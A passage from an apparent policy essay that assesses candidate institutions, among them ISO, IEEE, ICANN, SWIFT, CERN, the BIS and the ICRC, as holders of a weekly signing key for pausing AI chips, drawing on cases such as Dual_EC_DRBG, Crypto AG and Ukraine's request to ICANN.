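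Some IEEE projects give one vote to each engineer in the ballot group, and others give one to each company or university. To pass a standard, at least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and 75% of those who vote for or against must approve. Huawei and Nvidia can therefore vote directly in IEEE, whereas in ISO they have to persuade their national standards institutes.

Neither method is quick. IEC standards published in 2025 took an average of 32.9 months, according to its performance report (IEC, 2026). A key holder would make about 143 weekly decisions in that time.

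ISO's income in 2024 was 49.9 million Swiss francs. ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* attributes 45% of this to membership fees, 30% to royalties on standards that members sold, and 14% to ISO's own sales. IEC had an operating income of 36.1 million francs in 2025 and made its third operating loss in a row. It lists standards becoming free among the risks to its business. IEEE is much larger, with revenue of roughly half a billion dollars a year, mostly from conferences and publications.

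This funding is more secure than the UN's in one respect, because many buyers and members share the cost. But a signing office costing $30 million a year would use about half of ISO's income, and ISO could hardly pay for it by selling more documents.

### Rules that other people enforce

ISO and IEC have had a joint committee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and its chairman, Wael Diab, serves until the end of 2027, according to ISO. The European Commission, the ITU and IEEE participate as liaisons. The committee's work covers basic terms, data, trustworthiness and uses of AI (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

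ISO's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organization should manage AI by assigning responsibility, assessing risks, keeping records and correcting mistakes. ISO doesn't issue certificates itself, but a company can hire an independent certifier to check that it does these things. The certificate covers the company's management, not whether a particular model is dangerous. IEEE has standards on ethical design and on the transparency of autonomous systems, as well as an AI ethics certification programme that relies on outside assessors.

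IEC has the largest testing network of the three. In its main scheme for electrical equipment, 95 national certification bodies and 605 laboratories issued 134,387 test certificates in 2025. Laboratories in one country accept tests done in another, so a manufacturer needs to test a product only once. A compute scheme could use a similar network to confirm that a chip design contains the checking circuit. The network would be less useful for detecting a secret batch of chips, since manufacturers choose what to submit.

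A standards body also has no way to stop a product that breaks its rules. If anyone stops it, buyers or governments do, so these organizations have almost no experience deciding to withhold something.

### Handing out numbers

The closest thing standards bodies have to a key holder is a registration authority, an office that assigns unique numbers under a standard. ISO and IEC usually appoint an outside organization to do this. IEEE runs its own, which assigns the hardware addresses that identify devices on a local network.

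A standard hardware address has 48 bits. A manufacturer applies to IEEE, pays a few thousand dollars, and receives a block of addresses that share the same first 24 bits. The other 24 bits give it about 16.8 million (2<sup>24</sup>) addresses to put in its products. IEEE also sells smaller blocks of about a million addresses or 4,096 addresses. It records most owners in a public register.

Assigning blocks of device addresses to manufacturers requires some of the same virtues as holding keys, mainly accurate records and equal treatment of applicants. But IEEE's power ends once it has allocated a block. Networks carry a device's data without IEEE's approval, and phones now routinely use random addresses to avoid tracking. If IEEE refused a company a block, the company could make up its own addresses and risk an occasional clash. A similar office could usefully give every AI chip a registered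 number for inspectors to check, but it wouldn't need an authorization key.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Three episodes show how well standards bodies resist governments. In the first, ISO published a random-number generator that very probably contained an American back door. Devices use such generators to create private keys, so an attacker who can predict the output can work out a key without breaking into the vault that holds it.

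The generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working back to the number is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number s. It computes sQ, outputs most of that point's x-coordinate, and takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret. If whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ, they can reconstruct sQ from the output and multiply it by d. This gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret and every output after it. The output leaves out 16 bits, so the attacker must try up to 65,536 possibilities, which is trivial for a computer.

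*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the generator Dual_EC_DRBG got into the standard. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries voting in the responsible ISO/IEC subcommittee approved a draft without it. The US national body objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page alternative that included the generator and its two points. The standard ISO published in 2005 also included the generator, and the paper concludes that "ISO did what the United States told it to do."

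In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that the elliptic-curve points in the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a back door. ISO still included the generator in the 2011 edition of its standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had written the standard and engineered the weakness. That December, the subcommittee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 advised users to take note of the concerns and opened a review in *A Cautionary Note on the Use of ISO/IEC 18031:2011* (2013). NIST, which had published the same generator, later removed it from its own recommendations.

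Equal votes gave little protection, because one country supplied the text and few others had the expertise or inclination to challenge it. The subcommittee issued its own warning six years after the public one, and a key holder that slow to act on evidence would be useless in a pause. ISO also hindered outside review by charging cryptographers for the standard.

### Simon and Speck

The same subcommittee was much harder to persuade the next time. The NSA published two ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, in 2013. The US national body proposed them for an ISO/IEC standard in late 2014, and two of their NSA designers became editors of the project. Early on, Russia sided with the United States, while Germany and Norway, both US allies, objected.

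Many experts on the committee remembered Dual_EC_DRBG. Schneier on Security's *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms* (2017) quotes a Reuters investigation reporting that more than a dozen of them feared the NSA might know how to break the ciphers. They asked how the agency had chosen the ciphers' security margins and whether it knew of unpublished attacks. The editors offered a design document, which the critics found inadequate, and refused to answer the question about attacks.

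In three ballots the countries voted 15 to 8 (65%), 15 to 7 (68%) and 14 to 8 (64%) in favour. Only the second reached two-thirds. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained.

In its defense of the ciphers, the *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper*, the NSA states that it knows of no way to exploit either one and points out that a majority supported them at every ballot. It says it really needed 75% support, presumably because the next stage allows no more than a quarter of votes against. Nobody has shown that the ciphers contain a back door, but the committee was right to reject them on the evidence it had, because the designers would not answer a reasonable question. A key holder should likewise refuse authorization to an AI company that withholds test results.

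This is the best evidence of independence in ISO's record, but the refusal covered less than it seemed to. In November 2018, seven months after the Wuhan vote, another ISO/IEC committee, which deals with radio tags, published a standard for using Speck (ISO, 2018). A second edition came out in March 2026 (ISO, 2026), and the 2018 standard for Simon is still in force. A sponsor that loses in one committee can therefore succeed in another. A key holder would need a single body whose refusal binds the whole organization.

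### IEEE and Huawei

In 2019, US trade restrictions led IEEE, which is based in the United States, to limit how Huawei employees could take part in its work. On May 16, the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 affiliates on its Entity List, which restricts the goods and technical information they may receive. Six days later, IEEE (2019) issued guidance for its volunteers. Huawei employees could keep their memberships and attend open conferences, but could not review papers that IEEE had not yet accepted or join private technical discussions. They kept their voting rights, Converge Digest (2019) reported.

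Chinese researchers were furious. The China Computer Federation said it would suspend its dealings with IEEE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees*. On June 2, after 11 days, IEEE (2019) replaced the guidance and let Huawei's staff act as editors and reviewers again. In *A message from the IEEE President*, Moura (2019) wrote that IEEE had asked the US government how far the rules applied, and that it had to obey US law as a non-profit registered in New York.

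IEEE lifted the restriction quickly, and its lawyers' first reading may have been too cautious, but it acted only after consulting the US government. It had also cut services to members in Iran and other embargoed countries in 2002. Two years later, the US Treasury decided that IEEE's reviewing and editing needed no licence.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core standards, avoided most of the trouble because all its work is public. The IETF's *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* explains that US export rules generally exempt published information and so are largely inapplicable to the IETF. A compute key holder that published its weekly signature to everyone could make the same argument, but it might fail, because since December 2024 the rules have treated a licence key that unlocks controlled hardware much like the hardware itself.

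### How ICANN governs itself

ICANN is a better candidate than the standards bodies because it runs a service every day and already guards a key that machines worldwide depend on. It is also the best-known multistakeholder organization, meaning one that companies, technical experts, civil society and governments run together.

ICANN's board has 16 voting members. A nominating committee picks eight, the organization's communities pick seven, and the chief executive has the last seat. The communities include the businesses that sell domain names, the managers of national domains such as .de, the regional registries that distribute internet addresses, and ordinary users. Excluding the chief executive, each world region must have at least one director and no more than five. Serving government officials cannot be voting directors. Governments have an advisory committee, in which both the United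 States and China take part. The board can reject even the committee's unanimous advice with a 60% vote.

ICANN takes in about $150 million a year, mostly from fees on domain names, so no government can defund it by withholding dues. Verisign, which runs .com, pays a large share of the fees.

Until 2016, ICANN managed the root under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which approved each change before Verisign made it. In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up this role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. Some Republicans objected that the government was giving away the internet, and four states sued to stop the transfer. A federal judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on October 1, 2016. To replace the government's oversight, ICANN's communities gained the power to reject its budget and dismiss its board.

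The United States' transfer of domain name system oversight to ICANN is a rare case of a state voluntarily handing a global technical function to a private body. The transfer took more than two years to negotiate, even though the United States had hardly ever used its power to block anything. A government would probably give up control over AI chips much less willingly.

### Californian law and American sanctions

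ICANN remained under American jurisdiction after the contract ended, because it is a Californian non-profit supervised by the state's attorney general. In 2019 the private equity firm Ethos Capital agreed to pay $1.1 billion for the registry that runs .org, a domain many charities use. In April 2020 California's attorney general urged ICANN to block the sale and hinted at legal action. ICANN refused its consent two weeks later. The decision was defensible, since many charities had also opposed the deal, but the case shows how much influence a single state official can have over ICANN.

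US sanctions also apply to ICANN. It needs a Treasury licence to do business with some people in countries such as Iran, and has generally obtained one. Courts could be a bigger danger. In 2014 victims of terrorism who had won American judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea asked a US court to make ICANN hand over those countries' domains. An appeals court sided with ICANN in August 2016, largely because a transfer would have harmed innocent third parties. If ICANN held a compute key, a company whose chips had stopped could ask an American court to order it to sign, and harm to third parties would then be an argument against ICANN rather than for it.

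### Ukraine's request

The nearest precedent for a decision about a global switch came four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On February 28, 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Fedorov (2022), wrote to ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, and asked for three things:

- the permanent or temporary removal of Russia's domains .ru and .рф, and of .su, the old Soviet domain;
- help in revoking the security certificates of websites that used them;
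- the shutdown of root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg.

He argued that this would hinder Russian propaganda and help people find reliable information. He also planned to ask RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe and parts of Asia, to withdraw its Russian members' addresses.

Marby refused on March 2, for reasons quoted in internetnews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022). For national domains, ICANN mainly checks requests from authorized people inside the country concerned, and no agreed policy let it disconnect a country on its own initiative. Acting at one country's request against another would have "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system. Companies outside ICANN issued the certificates, and independent operators ran the root servers. ICANN's mission also did not include punishing anyone, "regardless of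 the provocations".

His point about root servers was incomplete, because ICANN itself operates the root server whose address appears in Fedorov's letter. ICANN could probably have withdrawn that server's machines, but this would have achieved little, since Russian networks could have used other copies. Removing .ru from the root would have done more, but Russia had been preparing its own backup for the domain name system, so the removal might mostly have cut off people outside Russia.

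Most of the internet's technical community supported Marby, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*. RIPE NCC also refused. The head of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, argued that unplugging another country is as wrong as a government unplugging its own. By contrast, SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, cut off several Russian banks that month under EU law.

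### Neutral, or unable to say no?

A favourable reading of ICANN's refusal to disconnect Russia at Ukraine's request is that ICANN kept its rules when breaking them would have been popular, since Ukraine had been invaded and most Americans sympathised with it. If ICANN refused Ukraine, it might also refuse a government that wanted its own chips exempted from a pause. However, the US government did not ask ICANN to disconnect Russia, so the case doesn't show that ICANN would refuse the country where it is based.

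The less favourable reading is that ICANN would never withhold a signature. Marby wrote that it "has been built to ensure that the Internet works", and not to stop it from working. ICANN recruits people who believe this and rewards them for continuity. During a compute pause, hospitals, companies and governments would beg them to turn the chips back on, and their training would incline them to agree. Olive (2022) told ICANN's community leaders in *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine* that no one actor can shut the internet down. A compute key holder would need staff who accepted that they could shut chips down and might have to.

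ICANN's refusal is consistent with both readings, because a strictly neutral institution and one that always keeps the system running would both have turned Ukraine down. Its reasons are more informative. ICANN's objection to taking sides would not apply to Buterin's scheme, in which withholding the signature stops every country's chips at once. Its objection to acting without an agreed policy would not apply if the policy specified when to stop signing. Its objection to interrupting service would still apply, and more strongly than it did to Ukraine's request.

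ICANN would therefore probably withhold a signature if a written rule clearly required it, and sign in every other case. That is a respectable way for a key holder to behave, but someone has to write the rule, and ICANN's communities would be slow to do so. In 2022, more than 30 years after the Soviet Union ceased to exist, Domain Incite noted that ICANN might still retire the country's .su domain once the proper policies had been approved. ICANN's communities also know very little about dangerous AI, so the evidence and the criteria would have to come from elsewhere.

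ICANN avoids deciding what counts as a country by relying on ISO's list of country codes when it creates national domains. It could similarly rely on an outside scientific body's finding that a fixed threshold had been crossed. This would keep ICANN out of arguments about AI, though the pressure would move to that body.

To hold a key, ICANN would also have to change its bylaws, which confine it to internet names, numbers and related identifiers. Such a change needs the approval of three-quarters of the board and at least three of the five communities with a formal say, and no more than one community can oppose it. Domain businesses would gain nothing from the change and would have good reason to fear that governments angry about a pause would also turn against the domain name system. ICANN would be more useful as a custodian, running a vault under contract for an institution that makes the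 decision. Its ceremony staff could do that work well, but the contracting institution should insist on at least one vault outside the United States, with a local operator that can sign even if an American court orders ICANN to stop.

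## Neutral states and neutral organizations

ICANN defended its refusal of Ukraine's request as neutral, but it is still a Californian non-profit subject to American court orders. A key holder in a neutral country may be safer, but how much safer depends on how that country defines neutrality and whether the key holder has legal immunity there.

### What neutrality promises

Legal neutrality is a narrow duty. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, a neutral state may not join a war between other states, let their troops cross its territory, or give either side weapons from its own stocks. It may still condemn one side or stop trading with it. Neutrality as a policy goes further, and each government sets its own terms, usually by staying out of alliances and sometimes by staying out of sanctions too. A country can also have a reputation for neutrality, meaning other governments expect it to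 treat them all alike. That reputation can last for decades after the country has stopped being neutral, or disappear within weeks even if the country has broken no law.

The legal duty of neutrality applies only in war, so it would do little to protect a compute key holder in a dispute over a pause. A neutral government could help Washington or Beijing put pressure on the holder without breaching the Hague Conventions.

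### What a host state can offer

An international organization normally signs a headquarters agreement with its host state. Police and court officers may then enter its premises only with its consent, and nobody may search or seize its archives. Local courts cannot hear most lawsuits against it, and its staff are immune from prosecution for their official acts. The European Central Bank's agreement with Germany also puts the bank outside German data protection law, according to a 2007 opinion by the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor.

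Under such an agreement, a company whose chips had stopped could not ask a local judge to order the key holder to sign. The agreement should name the vault, the HSMs, the private key and the card holders, because most existing agreements predate such things.

Immunity binds only the host state, so a second vault in another country needs a second agreement. Staff who are citizens of the host state often get less protection than foreign staff. Either side can usually end the agreement with a year or two's notice. A pause would last at least that long, so a key holder should ask for at least five years' notice. The agreement also doesn't physically prevent the host from cutting off the electricity or spying on the key holder.

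### Crypto AG

Switzerland is the obvious host, but the worst episode in its record involved cryptographic equipment. Crypto AG, a company in Zug, sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They had many of its machines altered so they could read customers' messages. Customers included Iran, India and Pakistan, according to Swissinfo's *Ex-cabinet members had knowledge of Crypto business dealings, say papers*. Many customers had bought Swiss machines because they did not trust American or Soviet ones.

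Iran grew suspicious in 1992 and jailed one of the company's salesmen, who knew nothing of the scheme, for nine months. The BND sold its share the following year, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018. Journalists from three countries published the full story in February 2020.

The Swiss parliament's committee on the intelligence services, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation (2020), then investigated what Swiss officials had known. It found that from autumn 1993 Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had reliable information that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company was exporting weak machines. The Swiss service let this continue and collected technical details and customer lists so that it could break the codes itself. It later secured continued access to this knowledge with the consent of American intelligence. It also failed to tell the responsible minister. Swiss newspapers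 reported that archived documents named at least two former ministers who knew of the company's dealings, so it is uncertain how far the secret had spread.

In Switzerland's defence, Crypto AG was a private company, and parliament published a critical report after an inquiry of only nine months. Few countries expose their intelligence services this way. But press reports prompted the inquiry, more than 26 years after Swiss intelligence had learned that foreign intelligence services controlled the company. Swiss officials knew that Switzerland's reputation was undeserved in this case, but they let foreign governments keep relying on it and benefited from that reliance.

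A key holder in Geneva should therefore assume that its host might learn of an attack on the vault and say nothing. It should also buy equipment from makers in at least two countries. It can then create its private key by combining random numbers from different makers' devices, so that a rigged generator in one device is not enough to predict the key.

### Switzerland's sanctions on Russia

When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Switzerland did not adopt the EU's sanctions and only stopped people from using Swiss territory to get around them. It began the same way when Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland adopts EU sanctions against Russia* (2022), the government adopted the EU's packages of February 23 and 25 four days after the invasion and immediately froze the listed people's assets. It also imposed immediate financial sanctions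 on President Putin, his prime minister and his foreign minister. On March 4 the government added trade and financial measures, which the Swiss Federal Council's *Ukraine* (2022) declared compatible with neutrality.

The Swiss government said it adopted EU sanctions against Russia because of an unprecedented attack on a sovereign European country. Deccan Herald's *Neutral Swiss adopt EU sanctions against Russia in break with past* also mentions growing pressure to side clearly with the West. Both probably influenced the decision. The government was right that the sanctions were legally compatible with neutrality, since sanctions are not acts of war, and it still refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine. Russia nevertheless put Switzerland on its list of unfriendly states. In August 2022 it rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland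 was no longer neutral.

On September 27, 2026, 70.1% of Swiss voters and every canton rejected a popular initiative to write "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution, according to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026). The initiative would have barred the government from imposing sanctions on countries at war, except for UN sanctions and measures against evasion, and from cooperating with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said that Switzerland would remain neutral and continue to decide on sanctions case by case, as reported in Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

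That is a reasonable policy for Switzerland, but a key holder can't rely on decisions made case by case. Switzerland is also vulnerable to foreign pressure. In August 2025 the United States put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, and Swiss negotiators took until November to get it reduced to 15%. A US president could do the same again if American chips stopped because an office in Geneva was refusing to sign. The host would have to honor the headquarters agreement even when breaking it would save a great deal of money.

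### Singapore and Kenya

Singapore belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states that began by staying out of both Cold War blocs. It trades heavily with both China and the United States, and has a very capable civil service and an AI safety institute. But it lets American warships and aircraft use its bases, and in March 2022 it restricted exports to Russia and banned dealings with four Russian banks, although the UN had imposed no sanctions. Its record on Russia therefore looks much like Switzerland's. Its courts and vaults would be as good as Switzerland's too, and Beijing would probably find Singapore easier to accept. However, the investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, gives Washington a reason to doubt Singapore.

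Kenya, another member of the movement, has long hosted the UN. Nairobi is the only UN headquarters in the Global South and home to the organization's environment and housing programmes, and the UN has been moving more staff there from more expensive cities. Kenya condemned Russia's invasion at the Security Council but imposed no sanctions. It is not free of ties to the great powers either, since the United States designated it a major non-NATO ally in 2024 and it owes China billions of dollars. Its electricity supply is less reliable than Switzerland's, but a generator can supply the little power a vault needs. Kenya would improve a scheme's geographic balance more than either of the richer hosts would.

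A key holder could have one vault in Geneva and another in Nairobi or Singapore. This makes it much harder for any one host to stop signatures, but easier for somebody to force a signature, because each vault can sign alone. If each host independently has a 10% chance of giving in during a pause, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The holder could reduce this risk by sending one vault's card holders abroad as soon as a pause begins.

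### SWIFT and the US Treasury

SWIFT is the best test of what happens to a neutral organization without immunity. Its network carries payment instructions, not money, between more than 11,000 banks and other institutions in over 200 countries. A bank without it has great difficulty paying anyone abroad. According to SWIFT, about 2,400 of its users own it as a cooperative under Belgian law and elect its 25 directors. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* that the founders chose a headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. People designing a key holder today might well choose something similar.

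The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that fights money laundering, made the first request for SWIFT's records in 1992. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was only a carrier, like a telephone company, and that investigators should go to the banks. It resisted such requests for most of the decade.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas on SWIFT's operating centre in Virginia. SWIFT stored a full copy of its messages there for 124 days, including those for payments between Europeans. It negotiated terms in private instead of challenging the subpoenas in court. It passed large batches of messages into the Treasury's "black box", where the Treasury searched them for links to terrorism.

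SWIFT told its overseers, a group of central banks, about the data transfers in 2002. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they decided that the transfers were outside their role, and many believed that secrecy rules barred them from telling privacy authorities. The public found out from newspapers in June 2006. In its *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006), the Belgian Privacy Commission accepted that American and European law had placed conflicting demands on SWIFT, but found "substantial errors of judgement" and said that SWIFT should have informed European authorities at the start. In December 2008, the commission concluded that SWIFT complied with Belgian law.

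By then SWIFT was rearranging its network. Its board approved a new operating centre in Switzerland, partly because of the country's data protection law. The centre was part of a €150 million project described in SWIFT's *Distributed messaging topology enables multiple processing zones*. From early 2010, messages within Europe stayed in Europe, where a subpoena in Virginia could not reach them. The United States then had to negotiate for access, and an agreement with the EU took effect that August, according to SWIFT's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*. It gives the Treasury access to data in Europe under safeguards. European governments have come to value the results. Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement* cites more than 58,000 leads for investigators between 2019 and 2021.

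Moving the data did not keep it from the Treasury, but it gave Europeans a say in the terms. A compute key holder would have less room for compromise, because a single copy of its private key is enough to sign. It should keep no copy in a country whose courts it does not want to obey, and its overseers should have the power and the duty to publish any demand for the key.

### Iranian and Russian banks

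SWIFT first cut off banks on political grounds in March 2012. An American campaign group had written to it in January about Iran's use of the network. On February 2 a US Senate committee adopted language that would have let the government sanction SWIFT itself. The EU then banned messaging services for the Iranian banks on its own sanctions list. SWIFT announced on March 15 that it would disconnect them two days later. Its chief executive called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented" (SWIFT, 2012). SWIFT reconnected many of the banks in 2016, after the nuclear deal.

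By October 2014, campaigners were also calling for SWIFT to disconnect Israel and Russia. In a statement that month, SWIFT (2014) promised not to cut anyone off unilaterally "as a result of political pressure". It would obey European law, but not informal demands.

That promise lasted four years. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal and restored its sanctions, while the EU stayed in and issued no order this time. The EU had tried to stop SWIFT from complying with the American sanctions, using a law known as the blocking statute, according to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018). In early November, Treasury secretary Steven Mnuchin said he had warned SWIFT that it could face sanctions itself, the Washington Examiner reported. On November 5, OFAC (2018), the Treasury's sanctions office, advised messaging companies to drop the listed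 Iranian banks. SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks the same day, calling the decision regrettable but necessary for the stability of the financial system.

The explanation may be sincere, since American sanctions on SWIFT would have hurt banks everywhere. Farrell and Newman judge that in 2012 the United States might have struggled to act against united European opposition. In 2018 the United States prevailed despite the EU's objections. SWIFT is a European company, but its directors are bankers whose employers need dollars, and that probably mattered more than where the company is based.

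In 2022, SWIFT again waited for a legal order before disconnecting Russian banks. Western governments announced that they intended to remove the banks two days after the invasion, and the EU adopted the regulation on March 1. SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks on March 12 and three Belarusian ones on March 20, with more in June (SWIFT, 2022). The practice has since become almost routine. On November 23, 2026, the president of the European Commission announced plans to remove about 60 more Russian banks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports* (2026).

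SWIFT's engineers could produce one signature a week on time. But SWIFT maintains that it has no authority to make sanctions decisions, and in the past governments have made those decisions and SWIFT has carried them out. During a pause, the EU could order it to sign, or the United States could threaten it again. SWIFT could run a vault, but another institution would have to make the signing decisions and protect them from government pressure.

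### CERN

Neutral organizations with immunity are harder to pressure. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has had immunity from both Switzerland and France for decades because its site crosses the border. Under its founding convention, it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", which is almost the same condition Buterin sets for one of his three signers. CERN runs one of the world's largest scientific computing networks and has its own certificate authority for researchers.

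Soviet and American physicists worked together at CERN during the Cold War. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's council announced in June 2022 that it intended to let its agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse. The Russian agreement expired on November 30, 2024, and roughly 500 scientists at Russian institutions lost their role in the experiments. The council kept a separate agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow, despite Ukraine's objections.

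CERN's council followed its own rules and took more than two years to end the agreements, so the decision was deliberate. But no treaty required it, and the member governments made a political choice. All of them are European except Israel. Neither the United States nor China is a member, so both would have to accept a key holder they had no part in governing. CERN is a civilian body, but being civilian does not make it neutral. It would still make an excellent custodian, particularly if card holders lived on both sides of the French-Swiss border.

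### The Bank for International Settlements

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel is a bank for central banks. Sixty-three of them own it, including those of the United States and China, and a Swiss headquarters agreement protects its building, archives and deposits. It funds itself and makes a profit of roughly a billion dollars a year, so a $30 million signing office would cost about 3% of its annual profit. National laws also protect many of the central bank governors on its board from dismissal at home.

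In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, the Czechoslovak central bank told the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) to transfer about 23 tonnes of gold to an account for Germany's Reichsbank. The Czech directors had signed the order under duress, but it was in the correct form, and the BIS carried it out. A compute key holder could easily do the same with a properly signed decision made under armed threat. It needs a rule, fixed in advance, that removes the vote of any member under arrest or occupation, and a way for card holders to signal discreetly that they are under threat.

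More recently, the BIS has acted in line with Western governments when they were united. It suspended Russia's central bank in March 2022. In October 2024 it left mBridge, a payments project with the central banks of China and several other countries, after people had begun to discuss using the project to get around sanctions. The BIS's general manager denied that it left for political reasons.

The BIS knows little about dangerous AI and would have to rely on others for evidence. It also has a conflict of interest, because central bankers are responsible for preventing financial crises and a pause would wipe out much of the value of the world's largest technology companies. Even if they are independent of their governments, they might be unwilling to withhold authorization.

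### The Red Cross committee

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has the strongest reputation for neutrality of any organization. It is a private Swiss association, but the Geneva Conventions give it a role in every war, and Switzerland and many other states grant it immunities like those of an intergovernmental body. Its delegates visit prisoners and report their findings only to the government holding those prisoners. International courts have accepted that its staff need not testify.

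The ICRC's security record is mixed. In January 2022 it found that intruders had reached data on more than 515,000 people, many of them missing or separated from their families by war. The intruders had entered through a known flaw that the ICRC had not patched, and had been inside for 70 days. The ICRC announced the breach a day after discovering it and published a frank technical account within weeks. It handled disclosure far better than ICAO or Microsoft did, but an intrusion that long would put a signing key at serious risk.

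Even with better security, the ICRC would have reasons to refuse the keys. Its principle of neutrality forbids it to take sides in hostilities or political controversies, and stopping the world's AI chips would be a major controversy. Governments let ICRC delegates into their prisons because the ICRC has no power over those governments. If the ICRC held the keys, a government whose chips had stopped could bar the delegates until the ICRC authorized the chips to run again. Prisoners would then lose the delegates' visits for as long as the ICRC refused.

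A pause imposed through the common signature would stop everyone's chips, but it could still favor one side in a conflict. In a war where only one army relied on AI, a pause would help the other. Holding a key would also go further than the ICRC's existing campaigns on technology, such as its call for a ban on some autonomous weapons, because those campaigns leave the decision to governments.

Signing would be awkward for the ICRC even in ordinary weeks. The weekly signature Buterin proposes would cover military chips, so the ICRC would be authorizing machines that armies use to choose targets. It could be blamed for a strike it had helped permit, and it could not stop signing to avoid this without also halting every hospital's chips.

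The ICRC would therefore probably decline, and it would be right to. Without endangering its access, it could still tell key holders, privately at first, how a pause was affecting hospitals and relief work. Otherwise they would hear about the harm mainly from the companies that were losing money.

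## Protecting a key holder from political pressure

Nearly every candidate so far is vulnerable during a pause, because a government or a major funder could cut off its funding or remove its decision-makers, as the United States did with José Bustani at the chemical weapons agency. Governments have designed independent central banks to withstand this kind of pressure. Politicians often want low interest rates before an election, while the inflation that may follow arrives later. Many countries have therefore passed laws that stop politicians from overruling or punishing the central bank officials who set rates.

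### The parts of central bank independence

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, is protected by a treaty, the European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016). The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, depends on an ordinary law, the Federal Reserve Act, and publishes the Act's rules for its seven-member Board of Governors.

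| Part | European Central Bank | Federal Reserve | Clause for a key holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, staggered terms | Executive Board members serve eight years, once only | Governors serve 14 years, and normally one term ends every two years | Nine members serve nine years, once only, and one term ends each year |
| Dismissal only for cause | The EU's Court of Justice may retire a member for serious misconduct or unfitness, if the bank's own governing bodies ask it to | The president may remove a governor "for cause" | A court named in the treaty decides, at the request of the other members |
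| Own budget | National central banks provide the capital | The Board charges its costs to the regional Reserve Banks | Governments pay in an endowment before any chip depends on the key |
| Ban on instructions | Members may not seek or take instructions, and governments promise not to try to influence them | The Act's section on the Board has no such ban | The ban covers governments and AI companies, and the holder publishes every attempt |
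| Narrow objective | Price stability comes first | Maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates | The holder signs every week unless a condition listed in the treaty is met |
| Duty to explain | Reports at least every quarter, and an annual report to the EU's political institutions | A record of votes and reasons, and testimony to Congress twice a year | The holder publishes its reasons with every decision and answers questions in public every quarter |

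Staggered terms limit how fast anyone can change a board by waiting for vacancies. A US president who serves eight years can normally fill four of the Federal Reserve's seven seats, which is a majority. On a board of nine with one vacancy a year, governments would normally replace only two members during a two-year pause. Governments could also refuse to fill the vacancies. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which no longer had enough members to hear new cases after December 2019. A key holder should copy the Federal Reserve Act's rule that governors whose terms have ended stay until their successors take over.

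No government can ask the EU's court to remove a member of the ECB's Executive Board. National central bank governors, who also vote on interest rates, are more exposed because their own countries can remove them on the same grounds. A governor then has two months to appeal to the court. In February 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption agency barred the governor Ilmārs Rimšēvičs from his post during a bribery investigation. A year later the court annulled the ban, without deciding whether he was guilty, because Latvia had not given it enough evidence of misconduct.

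A key holder could fund itself with a fee on new AI chips, modeled on the Federal Reserve's levy. A fee of $30 on each of a million chips a year would cover the $30 million signing office described earlier. But a pause would destroy chip sales and therefore the fee income. An endowment of about $1 billion, earning 3% a year after inflation, would cover the same budget without depending on chip sales.

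The ECB's meetings are confidential, though its Governing Council may publish the outcome. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, has to record each vote and the reasons for it. Secrecy protects members whose home governments would dislike their votes. A key holder could publish the vote count and the reasoning immediately, but withhold the names until a pause has ended.

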